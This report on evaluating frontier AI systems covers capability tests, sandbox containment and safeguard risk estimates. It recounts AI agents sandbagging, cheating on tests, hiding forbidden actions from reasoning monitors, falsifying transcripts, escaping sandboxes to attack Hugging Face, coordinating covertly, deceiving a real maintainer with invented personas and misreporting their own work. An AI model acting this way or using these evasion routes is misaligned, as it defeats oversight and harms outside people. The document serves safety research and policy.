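Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A test with safeguards on measures what a user can get from the product, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who had jailbroken it or stolen its weights. If refusal training stays in place during a capability test, each refusal looks like a lack of ability. For example, Claude Fable 5's refusal to rebuild biological tools did not show whether it could rebuild them.

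A regulator needs test results for a model both with its safeguards on and with them off. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks with its safeguards off and 2 with them on. The low result is reassuring only while the safeguards hold, and the regulator can see from the high one how much depends on them. If the model completed only 2 tasks with the safeguards off, and the testers had tried hard to get it to complete more, much weaker safeguards might be enough.

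A developer can therefore use capability results to judge how strong its safeguards need to be. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything it does. OpenAI also found the model much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol had less dangerous abilities, so the comparison does not show that the new model is hard enough to jailbreak for a model with critical cyber capabilities.

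### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of its operators was, and when some of AISI's research had taken place. The experiment shows that a sandbox can reveal a lot about the people running a test, but not that OpenClaw behaved differently as a result.

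If a model recognises a test, the results can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. It may act more carefully than usual when it detects signs that testers are watching, or it may treat a simulated company as a game and break rules it would follow if there were real victims. If GPT-6 Astra recognises simulations more readily than older models do, that could partly explain its higher rate of simulated supply-chain attacks.

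Testers can look for the problem by changing details that should not matter, such as file names or the apparent employer, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also compare test results with records of use after release, but these come too late to inform the decision to release.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because someone trained it to, or because it worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions.

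AISI used an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and published the results in December 2025. One team trained some models to hide part of their ability and left others unaltered. A second team, which was not told which models were which, could not reliably separate the two groups. Further training on correct answers was the most dependable way to restore hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the unaltered models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

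This drawback matters less for a capability test, because the tester wants to know the most the model can do and can use the higher score whatever caused the improvement. It is serious for a regulator who wants to know whether the model is deceptive. The game also used models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform on its own might hide it differently.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on the evaluation results for OpenAI's GPT-5. In the first, another AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not strategically underperforming. In the second, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Both checks depended on OpenAI, which had to give METR access to the reasoning and answer the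 checklist honestly. The first check also assumes that a model would mention a plan to underperform in its reasoning, and later evidence on cheating makes that assumption less safe.

### Models that cheat

Cheating undermines the other half of the lower-bound argument, because a success proves an ability only if the model really did the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to a goal by using an out-of-scope or forbidden action. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

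The researchers looked for cheating in the hidden-flag cyber tasks, which require a model to hack only certain targets and within stated rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and marked actions that broke the rules. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. Because it may still have missed some, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

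All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. With that many runs, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

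More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training strongly influence how much it cheats. Five models from two companies are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result suggests that developers could reduce cheating. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target and probing the testing software for the answer. When a setup mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure.

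Asking the models about their cheating did not work well, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it decides when to reason in writing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

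AISI staff also read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and they know of no case where cheating went undetected and raised a score. Reading transcripts is a sensible precaution, but it takes time and cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding runs with cheating does not fully solve the problem either, because the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut.

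### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Even honest models are becoming harder to measure. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and by almost 80% during the three months it could take to build a test.

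To locate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it often fails. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described its expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that models could do almost all of the tasks. The resulting estimates can be very wide, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end of such an interval is more dependable because it rests on tasks the model has completed, while the upper end depends on the few tasks long enough to show where its ability stops.

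Longer tasks also make the human comparison expensive and uncertain. METR bases a task's length on the average time of the people who completed it, and estimates it when nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting failed human attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A regulator can therefore rely on the trend more than on any single horizon, and should be wary of a rule that applies above an exact number of hours.

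Many important tasks have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update includes some of these. METR had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but thought much more work was necessary. Human judges score such tasks, so the results depend on how well the judges agree and how much time they have.

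Results from real work show why these harder tests matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. That is about the success rate used to define a time horizon, but these tasks were far shorter than 27 hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

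The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, since OpenAI used its own tasks and its own method of estimating success. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of existing code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might be much faster. A 27-hour horizon is therefore better evidence of how well an AI would do a self-contained job, such as attacking an unfamiliar computer system, than of how well it would run a company's research.

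### A test result that stopped a release

Evaluations can still change decisions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. But internal tests found problems with its tendencies. It sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

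The model had improved in one respect, giving up less often on difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within permissions. The two can conflict because a request for permission is also an obstacle to finishing a task. A capability test would probably have given a higher score for the extra persistence, and only a tendency test could show the decline that came with it. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

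The case is good evidence that a test can stop a launch, since OpenAI gave up a major product a day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standard is strict enough, because OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and set the standard itself, and was under heavy scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations. Comparison with a predecessor can also be a lenient standard. AISI had found GPT-6 Astra more prone to unauthorised attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models, so a successor could improve on it and still be worse than GPT-5.5.

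## Can dangerous AI systems be tested safely?

GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks took place in simulations, so they had no real victims. Two months before AISI published those results, agents in another of its tests tried a supply-chain attack on a real software project. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Both tests measured how well models can hack, and it is hard to measure that without giving them some opportunity to cause harm.

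### Why testers remove safeguards

Classifiers, like refusals, can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI ran its July test without the classifiers that protect its public products, to estimate the most its models could do. Anthropic describes testing without classifiers as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. AISI can also test models this way, because developers let it switch off their classifiers.

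Testers also give agents real tools. A human attacker can download software and look up how a system works, so an agent tested without internet access may fail where an attacker using the same model would succeed.

Large tests carry a further risk because they run many copies of a model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the break-in, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would escape would be about 86%.

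A model under test can therefore be much more dangerous than the public product. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its agents attacked computer infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### How containment works

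Containment has to make up for the missing safeguards. An agent's commands normally run in a sandbox, often a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Testers can delete it afterwards, and an attack inside it should not affect the machine that hosts it.

Network rules limit what the agent can reach from the sandbox. The strictest rule blocks all connections. If the agent needs a connection, testers can use an allowlist, which permits a few named addresses and blocks the rest. They can also send all traffic through a gateway that records it.

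Testers also need live monitors to warn them when these barriers fail, and a way to stop the agent and any others that may be doing the same thing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each, an agent had to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Of the tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that some were impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, with no internet access beyond an internal service for installing software.

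Agents that were stuck on their tasks found flaws in this service and used it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

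METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online, but its account also supports METR's explanation. Most agents had already worked out the correct flag. They kept going because they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

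Keeping answers off the internet would not have stopped agents that already had them, but giving the agents an accepted way to report an impossible task might have removed much of their reason to attack. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

METR's inquiry was independent but limited. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts were also not fully trustworthy, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated.

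OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. They rebuilt the affected service, which erased the message board, and restarted the evaluations. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's security alarm did not go off until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

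OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not run them on this evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said publicly it had closely watched only its "highest risk workloads". A hacking test with the classifiers off should have been one of them.

### AISI's incident

AISI disclosed its own incident in August. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

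Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer, who approves changes to the project, to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It is unsure how far the agent understood that it was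 dealing with real people.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of its sandbox. It had not told them what else they were allowed to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat going beyond the task as necessary to finish it, but agents sometimes acted this way with correct instructions too. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and accepts that it did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

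Detection was also slow. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring only picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour, so a faster shutdown would have helped much less than monitoring the agents from the start.

AISI had published a test in March of whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and in early July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration errors. Neither exercise would have exposed this problem, because the internet connection was deliberate.

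Simple mistakes caused other incidents that summer. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, a private testing company, had accidentally connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Anthropic found four incidents in tests run by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in an offline simulation, but it also had internet access by mistake. Telling a model this when it is false increases the risk, because it gives the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

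### What the testers changed

AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then made three commitments. It will control network access in its simulated networks more finely and require a justification for any internet connection. It will monitor evaluations as they run and be able to block actions outside the task. It will also design each test on the assumption that the model may try to exceed its limits, and check that every task has a legitimate solution.

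These commitments address the causes AISI found. The first should be easy to keep, since AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI was publishing results on new frontier models again by 28 September, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

OpenAI paused some training and began to require monitoring of models' reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If a severe alarm goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may be too slow, because during the July attack one agent gave another six minutes to act, and the second agent dropped its objections and went ahead. OpenAI wants to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. False alarms are easier to tolerate in a test than in a public product, because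 testers can run the test again.

On 20 September a model in training got out through the gap in network controls described earlier and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. It has removed live internet access from that training and built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

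OpenAI also had teams of its most capable hacking agents look for weaknesses in the new arrangement. They found ways out of virtual machines, but no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for jobs such as logging and checking identities. The agents found flaws in almost all of these that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws or tightened the restrictions, but its containment still depends partly on the monitors. The company now includes such attacks in its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

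### Ten practices from US agencies

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. They were the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the practices in five stages:

| Stage | Main practices |
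|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need; use allowlists and a monitored gateway; assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do; monitor several layers of the system; keep logs out of agents' reach; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | Preserve evidence; stop the agents involved automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | Rebuild from trusted copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
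| Report | Tell affected parties and the government; inform the public where appropriate |

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one where agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. The agencies also define a near-miss, and ask organisations to report incidents and near-misses to the NSA and to CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre.

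The practices fit the summer's incidents well. An allowlist would have made AISI's incident much less likely, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because they escaped through the one connection OpenAI had allowed them. The agencies seem to have learned from this, since they tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator who accepts that advice needs live monitoring even when the sandbox has passed its tests.

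The document covers people outside the test less well. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the document is addressed mainly to organisations that train or test agents. By the author's account, about half of the incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and Australia's government waited 84 days for OpenAI to notify it of one. The practices include informing the owners of affected systems, but the document is voluntary and cannot force testers to do so promptly.

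The definition also excludes actions that result from prompt injection. This helps researchers separate an agent's own misconduct from sabotage by others, but a company whose systems the agent damages would need the same warning in either case.

### Realistic tests and confined tests

The main argument for realistic tests is that attackers do not work in a sandbox. If an agent fails a test because it could not download an ordinary tool, the developer may choose safeguards that are too weak. Realistic tests can also uncover behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. AISI had not expected an agent to deceive real people to finish a hacking exercise, and an offline test would probably not have revealed it. But the people the agent approached had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

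Confined tests avoid that problem and can often answer the same question, as in AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports.

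Confinement creates practical difficulties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's stored copy of the web avoids some of these difficulties, but no stored copy can reproduce how a real person would respond to an agent.

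Testers can keep much of the realism without giving agents access to the whole internet. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and a list of approved download sites would have met most of that need. Testers can also leave on any safeguard that does not hide the ability they are measuring. In a hacking test, they would need to turn off a classifier that blocks hacking, but they could keep a monitor that steps in only when an agent leaves the simulated network. Clear instructions about forbidden targets are also worth giving, though they are a weak barrier on their own. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then attacked it anyway.

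A sensible default is to begin testing offline and add connections only for tasks that need them. If testers suspect that confinement is lowering the scores, they can repeat a small sample of the tests with wider access while someone monitors the run and can stop it.

### What this means for a duty to test

A law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities also requires someone to run a capable model with some of its safeguards off. The same law should therefore set conditions for the test. At a minimum, a regulator could ask for a written limit on what the agents may access, a reason for each outside connection, live monitoring, and a named person with authority to stop the test. It could also set a deadline for telling anyone the agents affect. These conditions would be excessive for a bank checking a loan model for bias, so they should depend on the model's abilities and tools.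 Common rules would also address part of Adler's objection, because no company would have to bear the burden alone.

Regulators should be careful about how many such tests they demand. If several governments run the same hacking evaluation, each run is another chance for an accident. Sharing results would reduce this risk, although some repetition is useful as a check on the first tester.

State testers should have to meet the same conditions as companies. AISI's incident shows that expertise and public ownership do not prevent the failure, and a government that relies on its own technical body may be tempted to play down that body's mistakes. AISI did disclose the incident, and it plans a review by METR. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to log all such incidents and submit the most serious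 to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. OpenAI and AISI both brought in outsiders voluntarily. A regulator that wants to rely on outside review after the next incident would have to make it a condition of testing, both for companies and for its own technical body.

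## How can a safeguard be judged against a particular risk?

After a safeguard has been tested safely, a regulator still has to decide whether it is good enough. The regulator can't require that nobody ever get past it. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make an AI system ignore them, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). His work builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a system with a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove.

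Vassilev's proof does not show how to find the prompt or how long the search would take. He suggests aiming for a state in which finding new exploits costs more than attackers can afford. This target is more useful because testers can estimate the cost. But the regulator also needs to know who the attackers are, since a safeguard that takes a skilled team three months to jailbreak would stop most lone fraudsters but few intelligence services.

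### The parts of suitability

To judge whether a safeguard is suitable, a regulator needs a stated threat model and information on coverage, effectiveness, durability, side effects and residual risk.

Suppose a chatbot has a filter meant to stop it from helping criminals write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The threat model might be a criminal who has a few thousand dollars and several months to spare but no programming training. Coverage is how many of that person's routes to harm the filter applies to. It might screen the chat website but not a coding tool that runs on the same model, or work in English but not in Tamil. Effectiveness is how much time, money and skill the criminal needs to get past the filter where it applies. Durability is how long the filter stays that hard to get past, which could be only a week if someone posts a jailbreak. Side effects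 include refusing to help hospital staff who are trying to remove ransomware. Residual risk is the harm the regulator should still expect with the filter in place.

A safeguard can work very well on one product and still fail overall. If the filter stops 99% of attempts on the website but half of all attempts go through the unprotected coding tool, it stops only about half of all attempts. The share it stops will fall as criminals learn that the coding tool is unprotected.

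The regulator then has to compare the residual risk with a threshold that testers can't set on its behalf. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts that setting this threshold requires public discussion.

Company policies often leave the threshold vague, so a developer could wait for the test results and then set a threshold that it passes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these policies, quotes one under which red-teaming must show that attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The reviewers found no number for how well the safeguards had to work. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified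 safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this circular and objects that OpenAI had never published the standard.

### AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives developers a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The institute also wrote a template with questions for each step.

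First, the developer states what the safeguards have to achieve. It can start from its usage policy, so that a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent this. AISI recommends adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it is assuming. These additions are essential because Vassilev's proof means that no filter could meet a requirement to stop everyone. A more specific requirement might be that a novice with $30,000 should need at least six months to get useful help, and a test could show that the developer had failed to meet it.

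In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards, which AISI sorts into three types. System safeguards, such as refusal training, stop someone with access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two types working over time. The list helps a regulator spot gaps, such as excellent classifiers with no plan for updating them. The process doesn't cover protection against theft of the model, so a regulator has to assess that separately.

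The third step is to collect evidence. Red teams can attack the whole system or one layer at a time. Developers can also run the model on a fixed set of harmful requests, or have other AI systems search for jailbreaks. A fixed set takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare, but it can't adapt to a refusal as an attacker would. AISI wants outsiders either to gather some of the evidence or to check what the developer has gathered. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, add that companies should publish results both with and without the safeguards.

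Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that previously tested well. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outside critics and publishing a redacted version.

The process makes it much harder for a developer to hide a missing threat model or an out-of-date test. But the developer still makes the final decision, and the steps don't include a method for estimating the amount of risk from red-team results. If a red team needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, a regulator following the five steps would know how long it took but not whether that was long enough.

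### From a red team's effort to an estimate of risk

AISI staff and outside researchers later proposed a way to answer that question in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a hypothetical developer whose chatbot could help someone cause large-scale harm without safeguards.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this an inability safety case. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards control them, as the developer in Clymer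 and colleagues' example does.

The example concerns novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered along the way. Red-teamers then try to get the answers in any order, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve that shows how many requests they got answered in a given time.

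Banning the red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The red-teamers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the product to pass.

The uplift model then estimates how many people would give up because of the extra effort. The yearly risk is R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, so the integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The uplift is R with the protected chatbot minus R with no chatbot.

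Safeguards change p(t) by making requests take longer. Someone who makes Q requests a day to the unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the person reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days instead.

For example, using invented figures, suppose an unprotected model gives a novice a 20% chance of success after 300 requests, which take 30 days at ten a day. If safeguards add 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same 20% chance. If half of the novices still trying give up every 30 days, half last 30 days and an eighth last 90. The safeguards therefore cut the number who reach a 20% chance by three quarters, though anyone who keeps trying could still succeed.

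The estimate depends on six assumptions:

1. Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
2. The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The chatbot affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
6. They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

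Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can allow for this by choosing cautious values. That works well for the fifth assumption, because although a real novice might skip requests that the chatbot refuses, the red-teamers can also pick the easiest ones first. Choosing cautious values is harder for the second and third, because a chatbot that makes an attack look achievable could lead more people to try, and one person's jailbreak can help hundreds of others once it is online.

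The developer also has to prepare for a sudden failure. Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that promises to respond within one month has time to fix the problem or restrict access. The simulation also assumes that the chatbot then behaves as if it had no safeguards, that a person's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the chatbot available to them, and that the jailbreak does not change how many people try to cause harm or when. News coverage of a jailbreak could easily make the last assumption false. A month would be far too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out, and the researchers leave such threats to future work.

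The finished safety case sets all this out as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the chatbot does not raise the risk above the threshold. The claims below it are that the chatbot is dangerous only along the route the developer tested, that the tests did not understate the danger, that the developer will act in time and that the safeguards will stay in place. A reviewer can challenge any one of these without redoing the whole analysis.

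Several branches rest only on expert assessment, including whether the requests are representative and whether the model's inputs are cautious enough. One piece of evidence is also weaker now. In 2025, the researchers wrote that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, but models have since become better at recognising tests. The researchers also argued that a model with bad goals of its own would have little reason to help a novice cause this particular harm, and that argument holds up better.

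### A worked example of residual risk

A simpler calculation, using invented figures, shows how much such estimates depend on their inputs. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a chatbot to cause a serious incident. Weak safeguards let 40% of them through, strong ones let 2% through, and 1% of those who get through succeed. The expected number of incidents is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 4 a year with weak safeguards and 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year with strong ones.

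If the regulator has set a threshold of 0.5 incidents a year, the strong safeguards pass. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Incidents a year, weak safeguards | Incidents a year, strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 people try, not 1,000 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.1% of those who get through succeed, not 1% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| A public jailbreak lets 20% past the strong safeguards | 4 | 2 |
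| Those who get past the strong safeguards are more skilled, and 10% succeed | 4 | 2 |
| Half of those blocked switch to an unprotected model that is just as helpful | 7 | 5.1 |

The strong safeguards are better in every row, but they meet the threshold in only two of the six. The number of people who try and their chance of success are also the hardest inputs to measure, because serious attempts are rare and secret. If each could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate for the strong safeguards would range from 0.002 to 20 incidents a year.

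In the row about skill, safeguards that block 95% of the people who would have got past weak safeguards prevent only half the incidents. This is because a filter mostly stops people who are bad at getting past filters, and many of them would have failed to cause an incident anyway.

The estimated benefit of safeguards falls even further when users switch to another model. Going from weak to strong safeguards then prevents about a quarter of the incidents instead of 95%. A regulator that assessed one company's product in isolation would miss this effect.

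Experience would correct the estimate only slowly. If the true rate were 0.2 incidents a year, the chance of a year with none would be 82%. If the rate were 1 a year, twice the threshold, the chance would still be 37%. A first year without incidents is therefore little evidence that a developer's rate is below the threshold.

### A worked example of false alarms

Side effects need to be calculated in the same way. Suppose the hypothetical filter described at the start still catches 95 of the 100 malicious requests among 10 million a day, but flags 0.5% of harmless ones instead of 0.1%. It then flags about 50,000 harmless requests a day, and only one in 527 flagged requests is malicious.

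This happens because malicious requests are so rare. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag only about one harmless request in 105,000. If people had to spend a minute checking each alarm, the developer would need about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days.

The same filter could work well in a specialised biology tool that gets, for example, 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them malicious. It would flag 95 of the malicious requests and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly two in three alarms would be correct. A regulator therefore can't approve a filter once and assume that it suits every product.

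Benchmarks can hide the problem. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test with more than 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, pairs each one with a harmless prompt and reports how often a model gives risky help and how often it refuses needlessly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark for the same balance in biology. With this pairing, a model that refused everything would score badly on needless refusals. But on a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, more than 99% of the invented filter's alarms would be correct. The regulator therefore needs the two error rates from the benchmark and the share of malicious requests from real use.

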